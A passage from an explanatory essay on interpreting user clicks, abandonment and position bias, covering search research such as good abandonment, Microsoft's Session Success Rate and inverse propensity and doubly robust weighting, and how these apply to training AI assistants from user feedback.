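These tests also do not compare the models' estimates of examination with where people looked. The Cornell recordings suggest that people look at results less sequentially than the cascade model and the dynamic Bayesian network assume. In both models, a user decides whether to click each result before looking at the next, but students had already viewed the second result before 57% of their clicks on the first. Both models also assume that a user who clicks the fifth result has examined everything above it, but the eye-tracker recorded a look at the first result before only 55% of those clicks. The models can estimate the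 average effect of a result's position and neighbours, but they are weak evidence about whether a particular user examined a particular item.

### What corresponds to position in an assistant?

Suggested follow-ups are the part of an assistant most like a page of search results. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the skip-above rule to Alibaba's Qwen app, which suggests further edits after it makes an image. The app usually generates six suggestions and displays three picked at random. When a user clicked one, the researchers paired it with each unclicked suggestion above it and left out those below. This gave them 173,071 pairs, most of which they used to train a reward model.

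A click on the top suggestion yields no pair, so all the training data came from users who chose the second or third. On search pages, this makes the rule favour lower results. The bias matters less here if the app shows its suggestions in random order, because each suggestion is then equally likely to appear above or below any other.

In a 14-day trial with millions of users, people clicked the new system's suggestions 32.7% more often than those of the old one. The trial does not show how much the skip-above rule contributed, because the new system differed in several other ways. In separate tests, training on clicks raised the rate of suggestions that did not fit the image, such as an edit to an object that wasn't there, from 3.0% to 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to clicks reflecting a suggestion's appeal rather than whether the edit is possible, much like the difference between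 attractiveness and satisfaction in search. When they added a separate check of the image to the training, the rate fell to 0.9%.

Random selection could also help measure position bias. Suppose the app picks three of six suggestions at random and keeps them in their original order. The third suggestion generated would then appear first in 30% of the displays that include it, second in 60% and third in 10%. Because chance would decide its position, differences in its click rate between positions would reflect the position and the suggestions beside it rather than its quality. Shuffling the three would also remove the effect of the neighbouring suggestions from this comparison.

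When an assistant displays two drafts, the user may read both and still favour the one in a particular position, as the Cornell students did with the top two results. The developer can correct for this on average by randomising which draft comes first. Suppose model A's draft wins 60% of votes when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Its 55% average suggests that users slightly prefer it, and the gap suggests that coming first adds ten percentage points. But the developer can't tell from the average which voters read only one draft, so an individual vote may not be evidence about the draft that lost.

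Where a passage appears in a long answer can affect whether the user sees it. A user who copies a command from the first paragraph may never see the warning in the last. If few users reach the end, their responses mostly reflect the opening, and training a model on those responses does little to improve how it ends its answers. Scrolling records can show which parts never reached the screen, and gaze or mouse recordings could narrow down what people read.

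The skip-above rule does not carry over to the paragraphs of an answer, even when the user has clearly read them. Someone who copies only the fourth paragraph has probably seen the first three, but may have needed them to understand it. Users choose among search results, whereas the paragraphs of an answer are supposed to work together.

Time on the screen is the nearest equivalent to position for a code completion that vanishes as the user types. A completion that disappears after 100 milliseconds has been visible for less than a typical eye fixation, so there is little reason to count it as rejected. A longer display gives the programmer time to look at the completion, but they may be looking at another part of the screen.

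However, leaving out all short displays could introduce a different bias. Programmers may stop typing to read a completion that looks promising, which keeps it on the screen, but keep typing when they see at a glance that it is wrong. Display time would then depend partly on the completion's quality, so discarding short displays would remove some real rejections and make the tool look better than it is.

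If a chatbot user copies nothing from the first answer, rephrases the question and copies the second answer, a developer might infer that the second was better. It probably did meet the user's need better, but that may be only because the question was clearer. Joachims and colleagues saw this when people reworded searches. The top result for a later query was better than the top result for an earlier one in 69.4% of the pairs they compared. A reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, so it should not be trained to treat the first answer as a poor reply to the first wording.

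An assistant's answer can also affect how people treat the content shown with it. In *Qilin* (2025), a dataset of searches and recommendations from a mobile app, users who received a direct answer clicked fewer results and began nearer the top of the list. The questions that produce direct answers may need fewer clicks anyway, so the answer may not have caused the whole difference. Still, developers should be wary of assuming that users rejected the links they left unopened beneath a chatbot's answer.

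Most chatbot answers appear alone and in the same place every time, so the position-based model has no variation from which to separate examination from quality, and the skip-above rule has nothing to compare. The dynamic Bayesian network also assumes, as Chapelle and Zhang acknowledge, that a user cannot be satisfied without clicking, although the description of a result sometimes contains all they need. Chuklin and de Rijke (2015), in *The Anatomy of Relevance*, propose having human raters judge how useful each description is on its own, then crediting the search engine for it in proportion to the chance that the user examined it. This corrects for the benefit of reading without clicking, which is usually the main benefit in chat.

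## Does leaving without acting mean the answer failed?

Search companies have traditionally treated a search that ends without a click as a failure. In 2008 Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims tested this assumption by comparing the normal search results on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, with deliberately worsened ones. In one series of experiments they simplified the ranking and then also shuffled its top results. In the other they swapped two, and then four, of the top five results with results from further down the page. They knew the order of quality of the three rankings in each series, so they could check whether users' behaviour reflected it.

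The researchers tried eight absolute measures, which summarise how people behave with one ranking at a time. These included how often users abandoned or reworded a search and how many results they clicked. None reliably reflected the quality of the results at the study's sample sizes.

A change in abandonment can easily go unnoticed in a modest sample. If two rankings are each used for 2,000 searches and users abandon about 70% of them, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly three percentage points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 16,000 searches per ranking. A worse ranking may also change what people do without making them leave. Someone who wants a particular paper will often click it even if it drops from second place to eighth, so the search counts as a success either way.

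The researchers had more success with interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list. In one version, the rankings take turns adding their highest result that is not already in the list, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. If the user clicks more results from ranking A than from ranking B, the search counts as a vote for A. Both forms of interleaving that the researchers tested identified the better ranking accurately and consistently.

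Interleaving works better because the same person, with the same question, chooses between the two rankings. An absolute measure compares one group of searches with another, and one group may happen to contain more impatient users or harder questions. With interleaving, these differences affect both rankings equally. If 600 searches produce a vote and 330 favour A, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, no matter how many other searches ended without a click.

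But those other searches don't count for either ranking. If ranking A's top result has a description that answers the question, a satisfied user may leave without clicking, and A gets no credit. Interleaving therefore avoids the question of what abandonment means. It also has no direct equivalent for chatbots, because two answers merged line by line usually wouldn't make sense. The nearest substitute is to show users both answers and ask them to vote, as the French site compar:IA does.

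### When worse results do make people leave

Bad results clearly increase abandonment when conditions are more tightly controlled. In *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search*, Abualsaud (2021) gave people factual questions and results pages with only one relevant result, placed at different ranks. The lower that result ranked, the more likely people were to give up on the page and reword their search. But these pages were much worse than a normal results page with a few items swapped, and the participants had a question to answer, while someone browsing arXiv may not.

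In a second experiment, Abualsaud tracked people's eye movements. Those who saw the relevant result were very likely to click it, so when people abandoned a page, they had usually stopped looking before they reached that result. Even someone who leaves dissatisfied may therefore have judged only the first few items.

The time people spend before leaving is also hard to interpret. In a third experiment, none of the results was relevant. People left fastest when all the results were about the same wrong topic, and stayed longer when the results were closer to what they wanted. A developer who treated a long stay as a sign of satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that some of these pages satisfied people.

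### Good abandonment

Unlike Abualsaud, who studied people who had to keep searching, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) studied people who had stopped. Their paper, *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, introduced the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page met the user's need. They sampled 3,600 searches from Google's logs in the United States, Japan and China, including only searches followed by no click and no further search for 24 hours.

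Li and colleagues first read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A request for a currency conversion would count, but a search for free ringtones would not, because the user presumably wanted to download one. This gave an upper limit on good abandonment:

| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

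Li and colleagues then checked Google's actual results pages. On average, the page clearly or possibly answered 70% of these queries on mobile phones and 56% on PCs. A results page could have answered a search for the taxi fare from New York's LaGuardia airport, for example, but Google's page did not. They suggest that phone users asked simpler questions and avoided opening web pages, which was slow and awkward on the phones of 2008.

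Improving a search engine can therefore raise its abandonment rate. If Google had added the taxi fare to its results page, fewer people would have needed to click. The overall rate can also stay the same while more people leave because they have the answer and fewer leave because they have given up.

All these percentages are based on the researchers' guesses about what strangers wanted, and the researchers give an example of how such guesses can be wrong. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the initials of one of the teams, to learn what the letters stood for. He found the answer on the results page. The researchers would normally have assumed that such a user wanted the university's website and had left without reaching it.

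*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they left, using a survey about past searches and a method that recorded their reasons as they were leaving. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with whether the user was satisfied. According to Abualsaud, the same research attributed 41% of abandonments to unsatisfactory results. If these groups do not overlap, roughly two in five abandonments were good. A developer who treated every abandonment as a failure would have been wrong about most of them.

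### Can other behaviour tell the two apart?

If leaving is ambiguous, what the user did beforehand might show whether they were satisfied. For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues gave 60 people five tasks that a results page could often answer, such as finding a recent sports score. Participants rated their satisfaction out of five after each task. The researchers counted a four or five as satisfied, and analysed 461 queries that led to no click.

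They trained a model on two kinds of signal. One concerned the query and the rest of the search session, such as whether the user reworded the query. The other concerned gestures, such as swiping, and how long each part of the page was visible on the screen. They repeated the test on a larger set of real searches, for which paid judges looked at the query, a screenshot and the queries before and after it, and guessed whether the user was satisfied. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that each method classified correctly:

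| Method | Users' own ratings | Judges' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Call every abandonment a failure | 68% | 55% |
| Call it a success unless the user reworded the query | 61% | 53% |
| Model using the query and session | 73% | 64% |
| Model using gestures | 70% | 64% |
| Model using both | 75% | 68% |

The second method, which a developer might try first, did worse than calling everything a failure. Judged against the user ratings, it recognised 93% of the satisfied cases, but only 45% of the cases it labelled satisfied were correct. People who had given up stopped rewording their queries, just as satisfied people did. The full model did better, but still only 59% of the cases it labelled satisfied were correct.

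Total time on the page had no significant relationship with satisfaction, but time with particular content on the screen did. Satisfaction was higher when a direct answer was on the screen for longer, and lower when people swiped or had ordinary web results on the screen for a long time.

The 75% figure probably overstates how well the model performs. Participants rated whole tasks, not individual queries, so when a participant was satisfied, Williams and colleagues labelled the last query a success and every earlier one a failure. Any query that a participant reworded therefore counted as a failure by definition, and the model then used rewording as one of its signals. The judges' labels have a different weakness, since the first two judges of a query agreed only 73% of the time.

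Even with more detailed recordings, it is hard to tell good abandonments from bad ones. Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020), in *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, trained a neural network on the path of the mouse. They had 107 abandoned searches from people who had just looked up a fact. They counted an abandonment as good if the person had noticed the information panel beside the results and found it useful, which was true of 77 of them. Calling every abandonment bad would have been wrong 72% of the time. The network's best AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A standard model using simple counts of movements and scrolls scored 0.61.

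Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't You Click*, recorded the electrical brain activity of 18 students as they searched. The students saw one result at a time and could skip it, click it or end the search. Afterwards they rated how useful each result had been. When tested on students outside its training data, a model that used the text of the results and the student's earlier ratings distinguished very useful unclicked results from useless ones with an AUC of 0.672. Adding the brain signals raised this to 0.718. On new search tasks, the AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.687. The researchers left out results with middling ratings, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

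Their students' ratings also show that a click can reveal little about a result's usefulness when the description is enough. The average student rated about a quarter of the unclicked results very useful. Of the 44 or so results the average student clicked, 13 were rated very useful and 14 not useful at all. Ye and colleagues had chosen tasks that people could often complete without clicking, so the contrast between clicked and unclicked results would be sharper in ordinary search. But using a chatbot is more like doing these tasks than like ordinary search.

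### Microsoft's Session Success Rate

Companies need a measure that works on ordinary logs, without electrodes or a rating after every task. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (2016), Khabsa, Crook and colleagues tried to include good abandonment in such a measure. The most developed version is Microsoft's Session Success Rate, described in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026). Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues designed it for search pages where a language model may answer the question directly.

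Trained judges reviewed complete search sessions, using video recordings as well as logs of clicks and scrolling. At least two judgements went into each label. The results for individual queries were:

| What the user did | Judged successful | Judged unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a result | 4,684 (93.5%) | 325 (6.5%) |
| Abandoned the query | 1,008 (53.2%) | 887 (46.8%) |

Slightly more than half of the abandonments were good, but abandonment was still evidence of failure. Users abandoned 73% of the unsuccessful queries and only 18% of the successful ones, so abandonment multiplied the odds of failure by about four, raising the chance of failure from 17.6% across all queries to 46.8% among abandoned ones. Abandonment was informative because most satisfied searchers in the sample clicked something. If only a fifth of satisfied chatbot users copied anything, an uncopied answer would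 be much weaker evidence of failure.

Hwang and colleagues deliberately included extra mobile sessions and sessions with several queries because they are harder to interpret, so the percentages do not represent Microsoft's search traffic as a whole. Sessions with several queries probably contain more failures than average, but Li and colleagues found more potential good abandonment on phones. The share of good abandonments across all of Microsoft's search traffic could therefore be higher or lower than 53.2%.

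The model that replaces the judges in daily use treats clicked and abandoned queries separately. It counts an abandonment as a success when the user spent a meaningful time on the results page, did not scroll down at once or search deep into the page, and did not then reword the query in a way that suggests a struggle. No single signal is enough, so a long stay suggests success if the user remained near the top and then moved on, but not if they scanned the whole page and tried again. The session's score is the share of its queries that the model counts as successful, so a session with two failures followed by a success scores one third.

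Hwang and colleagues tested the model on sessions it had not been trained on. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that the model classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.75 on all queries and 0.68 on abandoned ones, where Microsoft's earlier rule had scored 0.45. The new model still misclassifies about a third of abandonments.

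The harm from those errors depends on how the company uses the labels. Suppose the model correctly labels 68% of good abandonments and 68% of bad ones. In Microsoft's sample, about 65% of the abandonments it labelled as failures would be real failures. But if 80% of abandonments were good, as might happen on a page that answers most questions directly, only about 35% of its failure labels would be correct, and most of the answers a developer marked down because of them would have satisfied the user.

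An average over many users can tolerate more error. The share of abandonments that the model labels good is:

labelled good = 0.68 × truly good + 0.32 × truly bad

If a change to the search page raises the true share of good abandonments from 50% to 55%, the measured share rises from 50% to 51.8%. The measured share understates the improvement, but a company with enough users can still detect it.

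This works only if the error rates stay the same. Suppose the new page contains longer answers, so satisfied users scroll more and the model classifies only 60% of them as satisfied. The measured share would fall to 47.4%, although the true share had risen. Hwang and colleagues automatically check whether a change affects the availability of the necessary data, and they do not use the measure if it does. Complete data can still mislead when the same behaviour comes to mean something different, so they also recommend monitoring and periodically collecting new human labels.

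A system that learns from such a measure could also change users' behaviour without helping them. When Williams and colleagues gave their model information about what was on the page, such as whether it included a weather answer, its accuracy on the user ratings rose from 75% to 78%. They mostly left such features out because a search engine might learn to show weather answers everywhere to raise its score. Scrolling is harder to manipulate directly, but a shorter answer reduces scrolling whether or not it is better.

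### Checks against randomised experiments

Microsoft also tested the measure in experiments that randomly assigned users to different versions of the search page. Hwang and colleagues compared it with Sessions per User, which counts how often people use the search engine and rests on the idea that satisfied people come back. They chose 12 experiments in which Sessions per User had changed significantly:

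| Type of change | Same direction | No significant change | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation of results | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other changes | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The agreement on ranking changes is encouraging, but it comes from only seven experiments. Because the researchers selected cases where Sessions per User had moved, the comparison cannot show how often the new measure moves when nothing has changed for users. Sessions per User is also an imperfect standard, since people may come back because their first search failed.

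Across about 4,000 other experiments, the new measure changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as Sessions per User. That lets Microsoft run experiments on fewer users and decide sooner. But the count of significant results does not distinguish real improvements from changes that do not matter, such as changes in how people scroll.

Two experiments illustrate the measure's practical value. In one, a new ranking model increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment, and overall success did not change significantly. In the other, clicks got worse while predicted good abandonment improved. A team that looked only at clicks would probably have adopted the first change and rejected the second. Microsoft's teams instead investigated both further.

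The judges inferred whether users were satisfied from a recording of the session, without asking them. The model uses much of the same evidence, such as scrolling and rewording. Both would rate a user as successful if the user calmly read a wrong answer and believed it. The 0.68 therefore measures how well the model reproduces an informed observer's opinion, and the model could agree less with users' own opinions.

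### What does the end of a chat show?

A search company can compare searchers who click with those who don't. The developer of an AI assistant can't divide conversations in the same way by checking only whether the user left, because every user eventually leaves, satisfied or not. The end of a conversation therefore doesn't make it any more or less likely that the user was satisfied.

The point at which a user leaves may be more informative, but only if satisfied and dissatisfied users leave at that point at different rates. Dissatisfied users may stay if the product makes it easy to try again, or leave if a competitor is attractive, so leaving could look like a good sign in one product and a bad sign in another. Some developers have trained chatbots on whether the conversation continues, which assumes that leaving is always the worse outcome.

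Williams and colleagues assumed the opposite for search, counting the last query as a success and the earlier ones as failures. This rule suits someone looking up a sports score, who has no reason to search again after finding it. But chat users often keep building on an answer, as those in ThoughtTrace mostly did, and the rule would wrongly count those answers as failures.

Microsoft's signals would also need new interpretations in chat. On a results page, scrolling down immediately suggests that the top of the page did not help. In a chat, a user has to scroll to read a long answer, so scrolling may show interest. Rewording is easier to apply to chat, although a chat user can express dissatisfaction in many other ways, such as correcting one detail or supplying information the assistant should have asked for.

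Even deciding when a chat has ended is partly arbitrary. Hwang and colleagues end a search session after 30 minutes without activity, while Li and colleagues waited 24 hours before they called a query abandoned. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a bread recipe, bakes the loaf and returns three hours later to ask why it is dense. Under the 30-minute rule, the first session ended without a follow-up and looks like a possible success. The 24-hour rule puts both questions in the same session, and the second suggests that something went wrong, though the cause may have been the oven rather than the recipe.

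Customer support by text has a similar problem. A caller who hangs up has clearly left, but a customer waiting for a typed reply can walk away and leave the window open. If the support agent then replies and hears nothing back, the customer may have solved the problem, given up or not seen the message. A company that automatically closes such cases as resolved will count some customers who gave up as successes.

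The timing of the reply can separate some of these cases. A customer who left before the reply arrived cannot have been judging its content, and neither can a chatbot user who closes the window before the answer appears. Developers can exclude these departures if they log both when the answer appeared on the screen and when the user left.

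## How does weighting by the chance of being seen correct the data?

A developer who can't tell whether a user looked at an item can still correct the data on average, if they know how often users look at items in that position. Inverse propensity weighting divides each recorded response by the chance that the user looked at the item, called the propensity. If users look at an item in one of every five displays, each click on it counts as five.

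Suppose a search page displays two items 1,000 times each. Every user sees item A, and 30% want it. Only 20% of users see item B, which is lower down, but 60% of those who see it want it. For now, assume users click an item whenever they see it and want it.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who see the item | 1,000 | 200 |
| Clicks | 300 | 120 |
| Clicks divided by the chance of examination | 300 | 600 |

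The raw clicks make A look 2.5 times as popular as B. After weighting, B looks twice as popular as A, which is right, because 600 of the 1,000 users would have clicked B if they had all seen it.

Ignoring A is also stronger evidence of rejection than ignoring B. All 700 users who ignored A had seen it and didn't want it. Of the 880 who ignored B, only 80 had rejected it, and the other 800 never saw it. A developer who counted all 880 as rejections would be wrong about 91% of them.

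Let e be the chance that a user examines an item, and w the chance that a user who examines it wants it. Two lines show why the weighting works:

average of (click ÷ e) = P(click) ÷ e

P(click) ÷ e = (e × w) ÷ e = w

Weighting cancels out the chance of examination, e, so the result no longer depends on where the item appeared. This requires that the developer knows e, that e is greater than zero, and that people who look at an item want it as often as those who don't look would have if they had looked.

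Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used this result to train search engines. They score a ranking by adding up the positions of the results that users want, so a lower total is better. With raw clicks, putting A first gives 300 × 1 + 120 × 2, or 540, and putting B first gives 720, so A seems to belong on top. With weighted clicks, putting A first gives 1,500 and putting B first gives 1,200, so B belongs on top.

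Only clicked items enter these totals, so the developer doesn't need to know why users ignored the rest. The method also works when each search occurs only once, as in private email. Click models usually need many repeats of the same search to estimate how good each result is.

Some clicks are mistakes. Joachims and colleagues prove that the method still finds the best ranking, given enough data, if users who see an unwanted result are equally likely to click it in any position.

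Items that users never see are a harder problem, because they have no clicks to weight. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, point out that this happens whenever a system displays only its top few results. They adapt a method that economists use when data is missing for a whole group, such as wages for people without jobs. The method first models which items the system displays, then uses that model to adjust the estimates of what users would click. They report better accuracy than existing methods, especially when position bias is moderate or absent. Choosing at random which items to show avoids the problem for some items. Alibaba's Qwen app, for example, gives every suggested edit a 50% chance of appearing, but this doesn't help with edits that the app never generates.

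### The cost in precision

Weighting magnifies the effects of chance. If B happens to get 130 clicks instead of 120, the estimate rises from 600 to 650. The variance of the weighted click for a single display is:

variance = e × w × (1 − e × w) ÷ e²

For B, the variance per display is 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 0.04, or 2.64. If everyone saw B, it would be 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so the weighted estimate has 11 times the variance. After 1,000 displays, the typical error is about 5.1 percentage points instead of 1.5. The developer would need 11,000 displays to get the precision that 1,000 would give if everyone saw B.

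Only part of this increase comes from having fewer viewers. The rest comes from not knowing who looked. If an eye-tracker identified the 200 people who saw B, the developer could calculate the share of them who clicked, and the variance would be five times as large instead of 11 times.

Clipping reduces the variance by setting a minimum for the chance of examination, which limits the weight any click can get. With a minimum of 0.25, each click on B counts as four instead of five, and the estimate averages 48% instead of the correct 60%. Clipping lowers the typical error from 36 percentage points to 31 with 20 displays, but raises it from 5 points to 13 with 1,000. A minimum of 0.4 would make A and B look equally popular, and any higher minimum would make A look more popular.

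Joachims and colleagues tested weighting and clipping with simulated clicks on searches from a Yahoo dataset in which people had judged the relevance of each result. The simulated users examined the tenth result 10% of the time, and about a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the ranker trained on weighted clicks approached the performance of one trained on the human judgements. The ranker trained on raw clicks barely improved, since more data does not remove a bias. But with few clicks, the ranker trained on raw clicks did better than the weighted one, and clipping the weights helped.

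They also found that overestimating a small chance of examination did much less harm than underestimating it. Suppose a developer believes that 10% of users see B, when 20% do. The weighted total would be 1,200 wanted displays out of 1,000, which is impossible. In a real system with thousands of items, such an error might go unnoticed while a few lucky clicks dominated the training.

### Adding a prediction

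Doubly robust estimation reduces these errors by starting with a prediction. A model first guesses what share of users want an item, perhaps from its text, and the developer uses the clicks to correct the guess. If the developer could tell who had looked, the formula would be:

estimate = guess + average of (seen ÷ e) × (click − guess)

Here "seen" is 1 if the user looked and 0 if not. On average, the estimate differs from the truth by the product of two errors:

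bias = (true e ÷ assumed e − 1) × (true w − guess)

Suppose the model guesses that 50% of users want B, and the developer assumes that 25% see it. The bias is −0.2 × 0.1, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate averages 58%, compared with 48% for weighting alone. The method is called doubly robust because the bias is zero if either the guess or the assumed chance of seeing B is exactly right.

But click logs don't record who looked. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, therefore uses the average chance of examination at each position. For an item that always appears in the same place, this amounts to:

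estimate = guess + (click rate − e × guess) ÷ clipped e

With a minimum of 0.4 and a guess of 50%, the estimate for B is 0.5 + (0.12 − 0.10) ÷ 0.4, or 55%. Clipping without the guess gives 30%. Both estimates have a quarter of the variance of the unclipped estimate, so adding the guess removes most of the bias and keeps the gain in precision.

This version protects against the effects of clipping and errors about where the system placed its items, but not against a wrong belief about how often users look. If the developer assumes 25% throughout the formula and doesn't clip, the guess cancels out and the estimate is again 48%.

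In simulations where users saw five results at a time, Oosterhuis found that the doubly robust method needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match what inverse propensity weighting achieved with a billion. Rankers trained on predictions alone also sometimes beat inverse propensity weighting, especially with little data. An unbiased method can therefore be a poor choice if its variance is high enough.

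### Finding out how often users look

All these methods need the chance of examination at each position. The most direct way to estimate it is to move items at random. Suppose a search engine sometimes swaps A with the item in B's place. A gets clicks in 30% of displays at the top and 6% in the lower place. The same share of users want A in both cases, so the lower place must get 20% as much attention as the top (0.06 ÷ 0.30). This ratio is enough for ranking, even though it isn't an absolute chance, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the order.

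Joachims and colleagues used such swaps on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they exchanged the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. They then trained a ranker on 21 days of ordinary clicks, about 7,200 in all, and compared it with others by interleaving:

| Opponent | Weighted ranker won | Weighted ranker lost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker trained on raw clicks | 95 | 60 | 102 |
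| Existing hand-built ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |

Both differences are statistically significant and come from real users making their own searches. But the test covered only a few hundred searches on one specialised site, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

Swaps make the results worse for the users who receive them, especially when a result from far down the page moves to the top. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* by using differences between rankers that a company already runs. If one ranker places a paper second and another places it fifth, and chance decides which ranker handles the search, the paper's position is random, as in a swap. The developer can calculate where the other ranker would have put the paper, so nobody has to make the same search twice. If one ranker handles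 more searches than the other, weights correct for the imbalance.

The method requires both rankers to receive the same mix of searches. A randomised comparison ensures this, but a company that replaces one ranker with another in December may be comparing Christmas shoppers' searches with searches from earlier in the year.

Agarwal and colleagues checked their estimates against swap experiments on two real systems. On arXiv's full-text search, they divided about 53,000 searches between the two methods. The estimates mostly agreed, and those from natural differences between rankers were more precise, because the three rankers put about 93% of papers in different positions. On Google Drive's search, the two rankers gave the same top five results for three-quarters of searches, but with 878,000 searches the estimates still closely matched those from swaps. In simulations, errors grew when the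 rankers were very similar or when few users looked at lower positions.

These estimates assume that attention depends only on position. Someone looking for a particular website may stop at the first result, while someone researching a topic reads further. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method so that the chance of a result being seen can also depend on the context of the search.

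### Learning attention and relevance together

*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) describes another approach, which needs neither swaps nor several rankers. The chance of a click is e × w, where e is examination and w is relevance, so if either is known, dividing by it gives the other.

Their algorithm trains a ranker together with an examination model, which estimates how often users look at each position. For each batch of searches, it uses the current estimates of examination to weight the clicks that train the ranker, and the current estimates of relevance to weight the clicks that train the examination model. For example, if results that the ranker scores highly get few clicks in eighth place, the estimate of how often users look there will fall.

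In simulations on the Yahoo data, joint learning worked as well as learning each result's chance of being seen from an experiment that shuffled the results. nDCG measures ranking quality from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant results are nearer the top. Over the top ten results, joint learning scored 0.729 and the shuffling method scored 0.725. The same kind of ranker scored 0.704 with no correction and 0.740 when trained on human judgements.

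Joint learning also adapted to changes in behaviour. When simulated users paid more attention to lower results than they had during the shuffling experiment, the old estimates gave clicks on those results too much weight, and the ranker that used them did worse than one with no correction. A developer who redesigns a page should therefore measure attention again before reusing old weights.

Ai and colleagues then trained rankers on 3.3 million real search sessions and had professional assessors judge the results for 100 separate queries. For the top result alone, joint learning scored 0.433, compared with 0.363 for a ranker trained on relevance estimates from a dynamic Bayesian network and 0.357 for one trained on raw clicks. Over the top ten results, joint learning scored 0.421, almost the same as the dynamic Bayesian network ranker at 0.419, and the raw-click ranker scored 0.358.

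They couldn't run a randomised experiment on that search engine, so they couldn't check the examination estimates directly. The Google Drive study did check a different joint method, and its estimates were well off those from the swaps. A 12% click rate could mean that 20% of users looked and 60% of those wanted the item, or that 60% looked and 20% of those wanted it. Joint learning relies on the ranker to tell these cases apart, and whether real logs make that possible is a question of identifiability.

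### Ignored items as negative examples

Weighting the clicks doesn't determine how to treat the items that users ignored. Joachims and colleagues leave these items out of the totals they use to compare rankings, but training a ranker still involves them. To move a clicked item up, the ranker has to learn to place it above another item, usually one the user ignored.

*Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) shows that many comparisons between a clicked item and an unclicked one are between two items the user wanted. Suppose A and B appear together on 1,000 pages, and whether a user sees or wants one has no bearing on the other. On 264 pages, the user clicks A but not B, which trains the ranker to place A above B, but on 144 of those pages the user never saw B and would have wanted it too. On 84 pages, the user clicks B but not A, and inverse propensity weighting raises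 this count to 420.

The table compares the total weight in favour of each item with the number of users who would want only that item if they saw both:

| | A over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want only one | 120 | 420 |
| Raw clicks | 264 | 84 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 264 | 420 |
| Propensity Ratio Scoring | 53 | 420 |
| Propensity Ratio Scoring, capped at 1 | 53 | 84 |

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the number of comparisons that favour B, but leaves the number that favour A at more than twice what it should be. B still wins because it is much more popular. If only 35% of users wanted B, however, A would win by 279 to 245, even though fewer users wanted A than B.

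Propensity Ratio Scoring also reduces the weight of an ignored item that the user probably didn't see. Each comparison gets the weight:

weight = chance of examining the ignored item ÷ chance of examining the clicked item

When a user clicks A and ignores B, the weight is 0.2 ÷ 1, so the 264 comparisons count as 53, and the 144 mistaken ones as 29. Ideally, the numerator would be the chance that a user who ignored B had seen it, which is 80 out of 880, or 9%. But that depends on how many people want B, which the ranker is being trained to estimate. Wang and colleagues therefore use the overall 20% chance that a user sees B, which needs no information beyond what inverse propensity weighting already requires.

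This correction is rough because it also shrinks the valid comparisons, from 120 to 24. If users wanted B as often as A, the two should tie, but the uncapped weights would favour B by 210 to 56. Wang and colleagues noticed that very large weights could make a ranker reverse the original order, and found that capping the ratio at 1 worked well. In the two-item example, though, the capped weights of 53 and 84 are in the same proportion as the original 264 and 420. The benefit of capping must therefore come from longer lists, where the ranker has to fit many comparisons at once and gives more weight to those in which the user probably saw both items.

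In simulations on three datasets, Propensity Ratio Scoring consistently beat inverse propensity weighting once there were enough clicks. Wang and colleagues also tested it on hundreds of millions of real Gmail searches. They measured how high each ranker placed the email that the user had clicked, and compared this with a simple model trained without any correction:

| Type of ranker | Inverse propensity weighting | Propensity Ratio Scoring |
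|---|---|---|
| Linear model | +0.11% | +0.39% |
| Decision trees | +3.92% | +4.14% |
| Neural network | +3.91% | +4.11% |

Most of the improvement in the last two rows comes from using a more powerful ranker. Changing the weights adds 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues say is substantial for a large commercial search system. But they also weighted the clicks in the test by the inverse of the chance of examination, so an error in those chances would have affected both the training and the test. The Gmail test used past clicks and did not measure whether people found their emails more easily with the new rankers.

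A model that scores each item separately, as the simplest reward models do, can use an exact correction that Bekker and colleagues introduced and Oosterhuis describes. Each display counts as click ÷ e positive examples and 1 − click ÷ e negative ones. For B, an ignored display is one negative example, while a clicked display is five positive examples and *minus* four negative ones. The 1,000 displays give 600 positives and 880 − 480 = 400 negatives, which is what the developer would have recorded if everyone had seen B. The negative counts from clicks cancel the excess negatives from users who never looked. The totals are right only on average, and they vary just as much as the weighted clicks do.

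### When users click out of trust

So far, the examples have assumed that users click only what they want. But besides missing items they would have clicked had they looked, users may click items they don't want because of trust bias, which the Cornell researchers suspected in their students.

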